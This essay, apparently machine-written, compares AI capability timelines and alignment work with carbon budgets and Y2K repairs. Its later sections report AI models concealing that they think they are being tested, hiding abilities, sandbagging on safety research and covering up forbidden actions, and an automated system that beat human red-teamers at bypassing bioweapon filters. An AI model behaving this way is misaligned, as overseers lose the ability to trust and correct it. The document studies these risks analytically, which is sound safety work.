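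People emitted only about 250 billion of the 370 billion tonnes missing from the carbon budget. Scientists cut around 100 billion more after improved models projected that cleaning up cooling particles would cause more warming than they had thought. They cut most of the rest because unexpectedly hot years raised their estimate of past warming.

Different teams also disagree. The Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks CO2, put the budget for 1.5 °C at 170 billion tonnes, or four years of emissions, in *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025). The group counts this from January 2026 in *Key Targets 2025* (2025), the same starting point as Forster and colleagues' 130 billion. The two estimates are about a year of emissions apart, a difference equivalent to 0.02 °C of warming. For 2 °C, the teams agree almost exactly, at 1,055 and 1,050 billion tonnes.

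In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining carbon budget at 150 billion tonnes. If that figure starts from January 2027, as the previous one started from January 2026, the budget fell by only 20 billion tonnes in a year when people emitted about 43 billion.

Over a calendar year, the estimated number of years left in a carbon budget can stay the same or fall by more than one, even if nobody has made a mistake. This makes the number awkward to use in public campaigns, but scientists can explain each revision and say how many tonnes it added or removed.

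A cruder estimate of the date needs no carbon budget. Human-caused warming is rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so the 0.13 °C that remained in 2025 will take about five years, which is how Forster and colleagues arrive at a date of around 2030. This method assumes that the trend will continue, and governments can't use it to work out how much time a given cut in emissions would add. But it requires only temperature measurements and a limit, and AI forecasters have no equivalent of either.

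### Whether AI has an equivalent of TCRE

TCRE relates temperature to CO2 emissions, which people can control. Because it stays nearly constant, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 1990 warms the planet about as much as one emitted today, so scientists can add up emissions without worrying much about when they occurred.

The closest counterpart for AI would connect capability with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But compute doesn't accumulate in the same way. A thousand small training runs don't add up to one very capable model, although developers may learn something from each.

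Capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about AI improving exponentially or hitting a wall need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No such scale exists. A model that goes from 40 to 50 percent on a test may have improved more or less than one that goes from 80 to 90, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. Lewis concludes that every available measure can distort the true trend.

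Tests also become less useful as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers and researchers had used test scores to show that a model was not yet dangerously capable. By early 2026 this was becoming difficult, because models were solving most of the available tasks. Once a model reaches the top score on a test, researchers can't tell from that score whether its abilities are slightly or far beyond what the test measures.

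The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index to compare models that took different tests. On the index's original scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The index is the nearest thing AI has to a temperature record, and is much better than any single test. Lewis's objection still applies, because the index has the limits of the tests behind it.

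Even a perfect scale would not show the capability threshold, the level at which an AI could cause a catastrophe. Governments were able to choose 1.5 °C as a limit because the damage from warming increases gradually, but nobody can choose where the AI threshold lies. Developers could still agree to stop at some lower level until they are better prepared, and OpenAI has recently proposed a way to do so.

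### Perplexity as a shared scale

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

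Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" when their log-perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Pachocki also expects that by then current methods of checking alignment will be less reliable and models will be better at noticing when someone is testing them. So companies should agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after making a specified advance in understanding and monitoring AI.

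OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies respect the limits or what would happen if a company did not. They also don't yet say where the first limit should be, so their proposal has a quantity to limit, somewhat like temperature in climate policy, but no equivalent of the 1.5 °C target.

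The unit also has a practical problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get a lower perplexity per token and would appear closer to any limit than they are. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text, but for now they use different texts. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models on its own code.

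On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they are rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Companies could also shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

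The first drawback is easy to see in four OpenAI models, which Anthropic scored on its own capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while perplexity hardly changed. A limit of 0.89 would have permitted o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

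This is a convincing case against relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not suggest doing that. The carbon budget is also incomplete, because it counts only CO2. Scientists therefore set aside 0.10 °C for other pollutants and estimate how wrong that figure might be. A perplexity limit would need a similar allowance for reinforcement learning. That allowance would be hard to set because it would have to cover training methods that nobody has invented yet.

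Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage include a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds others, such as how the company divides its compute and how well it oversees its AI agents. People could use such measures to notice that the pace is changing, but not to work out how far away the threshold is.

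### How quickly a compute cap would lose force

A cap on training compute looks easier to enforce than one on perplexity, because inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity that compute requires. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They used the framework behind Epoch AI's index to compare the growth in capability with the growth in training compute, and attributed the improvement that extra compute couldn't explain to better software.

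If governments capped training runs at 10^26 operations and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model trained at the cap one year later would be as capable as one that takes 6 × 10^26 operations today. After two years it would match a model trained today with 36 times the cap, and after three years, 216 times. The number of operations needed to reach a given capability would halve about every four and a half months and fall by nine-tenths in about 15 months.

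To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the cap by five-sixths every year. It would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.3 × 10^22 after five. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule and make violations easier to hide.

If TCRE behaved like this, the carbon budget would be useless. The 360 billion tonnes in Forster and colleagues' calculation would shrink to 60 billion in a year, even if nobody emitted anything.

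However, the sixfold rate might not continue under a cap. Tom Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that some new methods may work only in very large training runs. In that case, progress might be much slower if developers could not keep increasing their compute. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the cap would take about 25 months to lose nine-tenths of its force. But AI systems that do research could push the rate above sixfold. A cap would still delay the threshold even while losing force, because it removes one source of growth.

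Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were among the most capable models at the time. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train these models, so even the input to their calculation would have been wrong. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

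Perplexity at least reflects improvements in pretraining software, since a model that learns more from the same compute predicts text better. For this reason the commentator Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers it a much better guide than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

### Disagreement about the speed

If forecasters can't reliably convert compute into capability, they can still extend the trend in capability itself, as in the cruder climate estimate. This works only while the trend is stable, and AI progress has sped up at least once. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over one two-year period as over the two years before, and that the pace changed in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found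 strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step.

It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fits two straight lines to the OpenAI perplexity figures that Pachocki published. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

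The jump might not last. LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep line comes from OpenAI clearing a backlog, and perplexity should fall more slowly once it has caught up. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks any more dramatic explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

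Anthropic's models show a similar jump, and its size depends heavily on which model marks the start of the faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year. If the trend began one model later, with Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The next 20 points would take about eight months in the first case and less than four in the second.

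Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, offers a less alarming interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the industry did not accelerate twice, and there is less reason to think that AI was already speeding up its own development.

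Both interpretations are plausible, and a few more models should show whether the faster rates persist. If they do, much of the time people wanted to measure will have passed by then. Climate scientists have a similar problem interpreting a few unusually hot years, but their revisions change the estimate of the time left by only a year or so.

### Forecasts of the date

Without a reliable calculation, people estimate the date by judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a survey from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than the 2060 forecast from the year before.

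The researchers also gave very different answers to two similar questions because of the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the 50 percent date was 2116, which is 69 years later. This gap is a reason to put little weight on the exact dates, although the answers to both questions showed researchers expecting AI sooner than they had the year before.

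Forecasters who follow AI closely have tended to give earlier dates. In December 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of general AI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best human programmers in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence around the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was 2028 when the scenario was published and had moved to around 2030 by November 2025.

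So the date moved about two years later in seven months. None of these forecasts accounts for events in 2026, and newer evidence has moved at least some people back towards earlier dates. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In response, Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research. AI was already speeding up the work more than Davidson had realised, and was also improving faster.

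Davidson separates this from the question of what happens after automation. The loop in which AI improves AI speeds up only if each step is strong enough. Davidson thinks AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of compute for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about compute shortages. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence, is far from inevitable.

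The loop changes how to convert remaining progress into time. Suppose the threshold is four years away at today's pace. If the pace doubles at the end of each year, developers cover one year's worth of progress in the first year, two in the second, and the remaining year's worth in the next three months. The threshold then arrives after two years and three months. A forecaster who knew exactly how much progress remained but assumed a constant pace would expect the deadline almost two years too late.

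## Defining a finished repair and carrying it out

An estimate of the time left is useful only if we also know how much work remains, which depends on what counts as finished. Y2K managers could look up a definition in a published standard, and climate negotiators can define it as net-zero emissions. Alignment researchers have proposed several definitions but have no agreed way to check whether anyone has met them.

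### The finish lines for Y2K and climate change

In January 1997 BSI, the British standards body, published PD2000-1, a standard with four rules for how software should handle dates. In Thomas's account they come to this:

1. The program keeps running whatever the current date is.
2. It handles dates in the same way before, during and after 2000.
3. Every date that it stores or exchanges either includes the century or follows an unambiguous rule for working it out.
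4. It treats 2000 as a leap year.

The fourth rule was necessary because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Some programmers knew that most years divisible by 100 are not leap years but didn't know about the 400-year exception, so they got 2000 wrong. Those who thought every fourth year was a leap year got it right by luck.

Companies increasingly cited these rules in contracts. A supplier and a customer could disagree about how bad Y2K would be and still agree on whether an invoicing program followed the rules. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the audit office of the US Congress, defines a compliant system more briefly, as one that processes dates accurately within and between the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including leap years.

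For climate change, the endpoint is net zero, where removals balance emissions. Governments argue about what to count, such as the CO2 that existing forests absorb, but they know the total has to be zero. Reaching net zero doesn't guarantee that warming stays below any particular limit, because warming also depends on how much people emit before then. A repaired payroll program usually stays repaired, but a country that still emits some CO2 has to keep removing it.

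### What it would mean to solve alignment

At least one AI company has made solving the problem an official goal. Anthropic (2026), in the first of its annual public benefit reports, lists "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five aims. Carlsmith has made one of the more careful attempts to say what "solved" could mean, in a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* For Carlsmith, someone has solved it when four things are true:

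- People have avoided a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.
- Some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases. They need only be able to obtain these benefits, whether or not they choose to.
- Someone has built superintelligent AI agents, which are far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.
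- Someone can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities, performing about as well as they would if they were trying their hardest to do what people wanted.

Carlsmith counts losing control as failure, but also recognises outcomes between failure and a solution. People "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as MIRI's proposed halt would ensure. They "handle" it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or under tight restrictions. In either case, people might still get most of the benefits by other means, such as narrower AI. Carlsmith would give up some of the benefits if safety required it.

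This is a deliberately modest definition. Carlsmith sets aside five stricter standards that other people sometimes have in mind:

| Standard | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to build the most powerful AI that is possible at all |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so without falling behind even extremely reckless rivals |
| Permanent safety | People never lose control of AI |
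| Near-term safety | They don't lose control in roughly the first few decades of superintelligence |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection |

Carlsmith doesn't require safety at all scales, mainly because people would by then have superintelligent help with the next step. If an AI trying its hardest couldn't find a safe way to build a stronger one, people planning today wouldn't have found one either. Complete alignment seems necessary only on the assumption, which Carlsmith doesn't accept, that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence and any small error in its values would therefore decide the future.

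Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment is modest enough that one developer could meet it while a dangerous AI was already loose, or while a less careful rival was about to lose control of another. Carlsmith says that a solution of this kind is not enough by itself. In the race framing, humanity could still lose after a runner crosses this finish line.

The definition also doesn't give developers a test they could apply in time. It covers only people who have already built superintelligent agents, whereas the owner of a payroll system could check the system against PD2000-1 in 1998. Anyone who wants to know beforehand whether building such an agent is safe has to predict whether they would meet the definition.

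Even afterwards, the result could be hard to judge. To check the fourth condition, an evaluator has to know how well the AI would perform if it tried, and an AI that hides an ability looks much like one that lacks it. The first condition depends on what the designers intended, which can also be unclear. Carlsmith imagines a company whose written principles imply that its AI should lie about its safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, although nobody at the company considered that case. It is hard to say whether such a lie would count as intended. Carlsmith replies that the cases that matter most are flagrant, since no company intends its AI to kill everyone. This seems right, but it means the definition is clearest about the disasters that people would least want to wait for.

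Without a test to rely on, companies argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Some of the supporting claims are weaker. For example, one says that the company's training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. A reader can accept or dispute each step, but there is no score at which a model passes, so two careful readers could agree about all the experiments and still disagree about whether the work is finished.

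### How organisations repaired their systems

Y2K projects had a standard structure. Staff made an inventory of their systems, evaluated which ones had a date problem, corrected or replaced those, and put the results into service. GAO's guide divides the same work into five phases:

1. **Awareness.** Executives learn what the problem could do to the organisation, appoint a manager and promise support.
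2. **Assessment.** Staff list every system, find out what depends on it and decide which to repair first.
3. **Renovation.** Programmers convert, replace or retire the systems.
4. **Validation.** Staff test the results, which GAO expected to take more than a year and perhaps over half the budget.
5. **Implementation.** The repaired systems go into service, often alongside others that still use two-digit years.

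The inventory was difficult. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Many companies also no longer had the latest source code, the readable version of a program that programmers edit. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident of being able to rebuild the key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically made corrections in their own copies, documented nothing and left for better-paid jobs.

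Most of what people examined turned out to be harmless. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control factory equipment. About a tenth of them used dates, and 4 percent of that tenth, or roughly three computers, had a fault. Kraft still had to check all 832 because it considered every one critical to the quality or safety of its food.

Few organisations had time to repair everything, so GAO told agencies to rank their systems. Agencies had to repair or replace mission-critical systems, were advised to do the same for those with important supporting functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. In ranking systems, they also had to consider how soon each would fail and how much damage the failure would do.

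Organisations could not switch everything over on the same day, so a repaired pension system might send the year as 2003 to a tax system that still expected 03. Programmers wrote "bridges" to convert dates as they passed between such systems.

The phases also let officials measure progress and spot delays early. GAO recommended measures such as the percentage of systems that had reached validation or implementation. At the end of August 1997, only 12 of 24 federal departments and major agencies had finished their assessments, and the other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the expected cost. GAO wanted renovation done by mid-1998, so it was clear more than two years before the deadline that most of the work was behind schedule.

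### Expansion, windowing and replacement

Programmers had three main ways to deal with a system that had the fault, and Thomas compares them:

| Method | What it involved | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | Adding the century to every year in programs, files and databases | Dates became unambiguous for good | Costly, with extensive testing and matching changes in connected systems |
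| Windowing | Keeping two-digit years and having the program infer the century | Cheaper, and simpler to test | Temporary, and easy to get wrong in places |
| Replacement | Installing a new system | No need to repair old code | Companies added new features, and the projects often overran |

Suppliers and consultants often recommended replacement because it was more profitable for them. Expansion was technically the best repair, but a company that expanded its dates had to coordinate with everyone who exchanged data with it. Windowing involved many small changes inside each program. O'Gara (2020) reports a New Scientist estimate that windowing was used in 80 percent of the computers fixed in 1999.

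Suppose a program reads the two-digit years 00–19 as 2000–2019 and 20–99 as 1920–1999. In 2019 it correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1950 as 2019 − 1950 = 69. On 1 January 2020 it reads the current year, 20, as 1920 and calculates the person's age as 1920 − 1950 = −30. A program that handles future dates fails sooner. If a library sells a two-year membership in June 2019, the program reads the expiry year, 21, as 1921, and the card appears to have expired 98 years before the sale.

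The owner could choose a later cut-off, but two digits can distinguish only 100 years, so each year added to the end of the range removes one from the start. A program that reads 00–49 as 2000–2049 will work for another 30 years, but it will read a birth year of 1935 as 2035, which a pension fund could hardly accept. Connected systems also needed the same cut-off, because otherwise one company's system could read "25" as 2025 while another's read it as 1925.

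Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves with the current date. A window that runs from 80 years ago to 19 years ahead covers 1920–2019 in the year 2000 and 1930–2029 in 2010. A sliding window never expires, but the meaning of old records can change. In 2000, a birth year stored as 25 means 1925, but in 2010 it means 2025.

Windowing also shows that even a written definition of a finished repair can be ambiguous. The third rule of PD2000-1 allowed windowing because the program had an unambiguous way to infer the century. But the first rule, read strictly, prohibited it, because a fixed window will eventually meet a current date it can't handle.

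### When the windows expired

O'Gara quotes Dylan Mulvin, a historian of technology at the London School of Economics, who considers windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only postponed the problem. That seems harsh on a company that began its repairs in 1999, when the alternative was probably an unfinished expansion. But companies that used windowing were assuming that they would replace their old programs within twenty years, and programmers had made the same kind of assumption before. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written programs with two-digit years in the 1960s and 1970s and never imagined that they would last more than a few years.

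Some systems did fail at the start of 2020. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* warned customers that unpatched copies of its software, which companies use to search their computer records, would stop recognising such dates. Splunk was founded in 2003, so this can't have been a leftover Y2K repair, although the cut-off had much the same effect.

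Parking meters in New York stopped accepting card payments. Journalists linked this to Y2K too, but the evidence is weaker, because the software may have had a deliberate end date rather than mistaking 2020 for 1920. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) attributes the failure to an anti-fraud setting that the manufacturer, Parkeon, had not updated. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) reports that, according to the city's transport department, someone had configured the payment software to end on 1 January 2020.

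These cases don't show how often windows expired. Thomas pointed out in 2017 that nobody knows how many systems still have one. But the remaining failures should be spread over decades because owners chose different cut-offs. In Thomas's view, Y2K was especially serious because many unrelated systems could fail at once, and windowing at least made that less likely to happen again.

### What the repairs cost and why late starters gained

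The price of repair began at one to two dollars per line of code in 1996, so an accounting program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 to repair. Forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above four dollars a line by 1998, which would have raised the cost of the same job to more than $1.2 million. Tools eventually brought the price down to a few pennies a line, and at three cents the job would have cost about $9,000.

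Specialist companies wrote these tools to scan programs and data for two-digit years, but the whole effort was still expensive. Deloitte needed so many consultants for General Motors in Europe that it hired an aircraft hangar to put them in. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

Companies that started late gained from the falling price and from other people's discoveries. Once a large customer had made a supplier correct a product, every other customer could use the corrected version. News of failures also helped. On the last day of 1996, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the day of the year, 366, from 366. The result was zero where the software required a positive number, and it shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard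 about the failure in time and switched to manual control. This was a leap-year bug, but Y2K repairs spread in the same way.

The New York Stock Exchange started early and spent seven years and $30 million on its repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that starting late had an economic advantage, because the countries most dependent on computers had started early and paid for the tools. If every company had waited for the price of repairs to fall, nobody would have paid for the tools that lowered it.

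An AI developer that is behind its rivals might gain in the same way. Carlsmith notes that developers who share safety techniques make it easier for others to be careful. But the leading developer, which will probably reach the capability threshold first, has nobody to borrow from. The fastest AI developer sets the deadline and most needs a finished repair, whereas in Y2K everyone faced the same date and the slowest could copy the fastest.

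### Whether alignment has an inventory, a known fix or a unit cost

Kevin Schick of Gartner, quoted at the front of GAO's guide, said that the year 2000 problem "is not rocket science" and that the difficulty lay in the size of the job. Alignment is nearly the reverse, because there are only a few dozen frontier AI models to repair but nobody is sure how to repair them.

Developers can easily list their models, but not the faults in each one. Y2K tools could search for two-digit years because the fault had a recognisable form in the code. Alignment researchers know which behaviours worry them, such as resisting shutdown or misrepresenting abilities, but not what those behaviours look like inside a model before they occur. A language model also has no source code in the usual sense, only billions of numbers adjusted during training. GAO told agencies to mark systems without source code or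 documentation as non-repairable, and every large language model would be non-repairable by that standard.

The nearest thing to a Y2K scanner comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. One turns the model's internal activity at some point into ordinary text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. A better reconstruction implies that the text contains more information about the activity.

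Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An inventory needs to include hidden facts of this kind. The training rewards the pair for good reconstructions, not directly for true explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A Y2K scanner could also miss a date, but there was no doubt that its report described the program.

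Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In one early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100 percent were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to would give researchers something like readable source code, not a list of bugs.

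Whether alignment has a known fix is more disputed. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now runs research at the nonprofit Resolution, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies plan to train a model to have a generally good character, use AI to help supervise AI so that supervision keeps pace, and monitor the result closely. Irving thinks this combination could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

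Irving has seen a fix work only for the kind of request it covered. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When researchers then trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

A repair like this resembles a windowed program, which works only within its range. A programmer who chose the window 00–19 knew that it would expire at the end of 2019, but nobody knows how capable a model can become before today's alignment methods stop working. In *Returning to ARC*, a researcher guesses that there is a 20–30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If that guess is right, the methods will more likely than not last that long, which is better news than the claim that no fix exists. But they could fail for many models at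 once, and the same researcher says that developers may then have few other options.

Without an inventory or a settled fix, alignment can't have a unit cost. The closest idea is the "alignment tax", the extra time and resources needed to make an AI system safe. Irving suggests that during a temporary pause developers could use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower, which is a rough guide to how much slowdown they might accept. An alignment manager can't turn that figure into a budget request the way a Y2K manager could, by multiplying the price per line of code by the number of lines, because the figure is speculative and there is no count of repairs to multiply it by.

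### Tools that might speed up both sides

Many researchers hope that AI will do for alignment what scanning tools did for Y2K. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with getting safe help from advanced AI in handling what comes next, including the design of later AI systems. This help could start before superintelligence, with AI near human level that is already capable enough to radically improve the situation. Carlsmith calls such systems a key source of hope.

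Irving expects theoretical work on alignment to be unusually easy to automate. AI can propose a conjecture, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check a proof. For Resolution, a useful result might show that one family of training methods works while another fails when it meets a particular obstacle, so companies know which to abandon. Resolution doesn't necessarily aim to prove that a whole AI system is safe. Even a valid proof could mislead companies if its assumptions don't fit the models they build.

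Automation has already sped up at least one kind of safety work. In 2026 Anthropic ran bug bounties, competitions that paid outsiders to find ways past the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons. It then gave an automated system the same eight questions used in the competitions and tested it against three generations of the filters. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the competitions had taken weeks or months.

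This is about as close to a Y2K tool as AI safety has come, and it worked on a problem where success is easy to recognise, because an attack either gets past the filter or doesn't. Success is harder to recognise in much of alignment. Models are now much stronger on problems whose answers are simple to check than on "fuzzy" work that calls for judgement and long-term planning, and Irving is less sure whether this gap will last than about anything else in AI progress. If it does, automation will help least with deciding whether an alignment method will still work on a more capable model. MIRI's doubt about crash programmes, that few people can tell a sound solution from a bad one, would then apply equally to solutions that AI proposes.

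An AI that does alignment research could also deliberately do the work badly if it is misaligned, which was not a risk with Y2K tools. Anthropic discusses "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat in its risk report. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability, and it would be hard to notice if an AI did a little of it across many tasks.

The most important difference is that Y2K tools did not bring the year 2000 any closer, whereas AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, which would bring the alignment deadline closer. Suppose that at today's pace capability will reach the threshold in eight years and alignment will be ready in twelve. If AI triples the speed of both, capability reaches the threshold in two years and eight months, and alignment is ready in four years. The gap shrinks from four years to 16 months, but alignment is still late,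 and governments have much less time to agree on a slowdown.

For alignment research to finish first in this example, AI would have to speed it up more than 4.5 times while capability progress speeds up only threefold. Developers could achieve this by assigning more of their automated researchers to alignment. One careful company could not do it alone if others used their automated researchers to build more capable AI, and those others would gain an advantage because more capable AI does better research. Cheaper repair tools helped everyone with a Y2K problem, but faster research helps alignment only if alignment gets the larger share of the speedup.

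### Research programmes that set their own dates

AI companies have sometimes set deadlines for alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale.

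OpenAI said that success would include convincing other researchers in machine learning and safety that the problem was solved. This criterion was much vaguer than PD2000-1, but at least the company could not declare by itself that it had been met. The team produced some research, including an experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its own ability.

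OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. The programme therefore provides little evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It does show that a company can set a deadline for a research team and then dissolve the team before the deadline arrives. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued to work on automating alignment research.

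Anthropic set a narrower goal. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and growing model intelligence, and wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is hard to check without an inventory of problems, because a team that finds 50 can't tell whether it has found most of them unless it knows roughly how many there are.

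In December 2026, the interpretability team announced a change of priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand how models work by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while methods that turn internal activity into text were progressing well and had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on its models.

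The change isn't simply a retreat from the 2027 goal, because that goal was to detect problems, not to explain everything. Lindsey gives urgent reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. But Lindsey says the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, so investigators can't yet count on them to detect most problems.

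Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. Two leading teams have therefore found complete understanding too slow or too uncertain to be their main aim. Y2K managers made a similar choice when they lacked time for date expansion and used windowing instead, but they knew that expansion would work.

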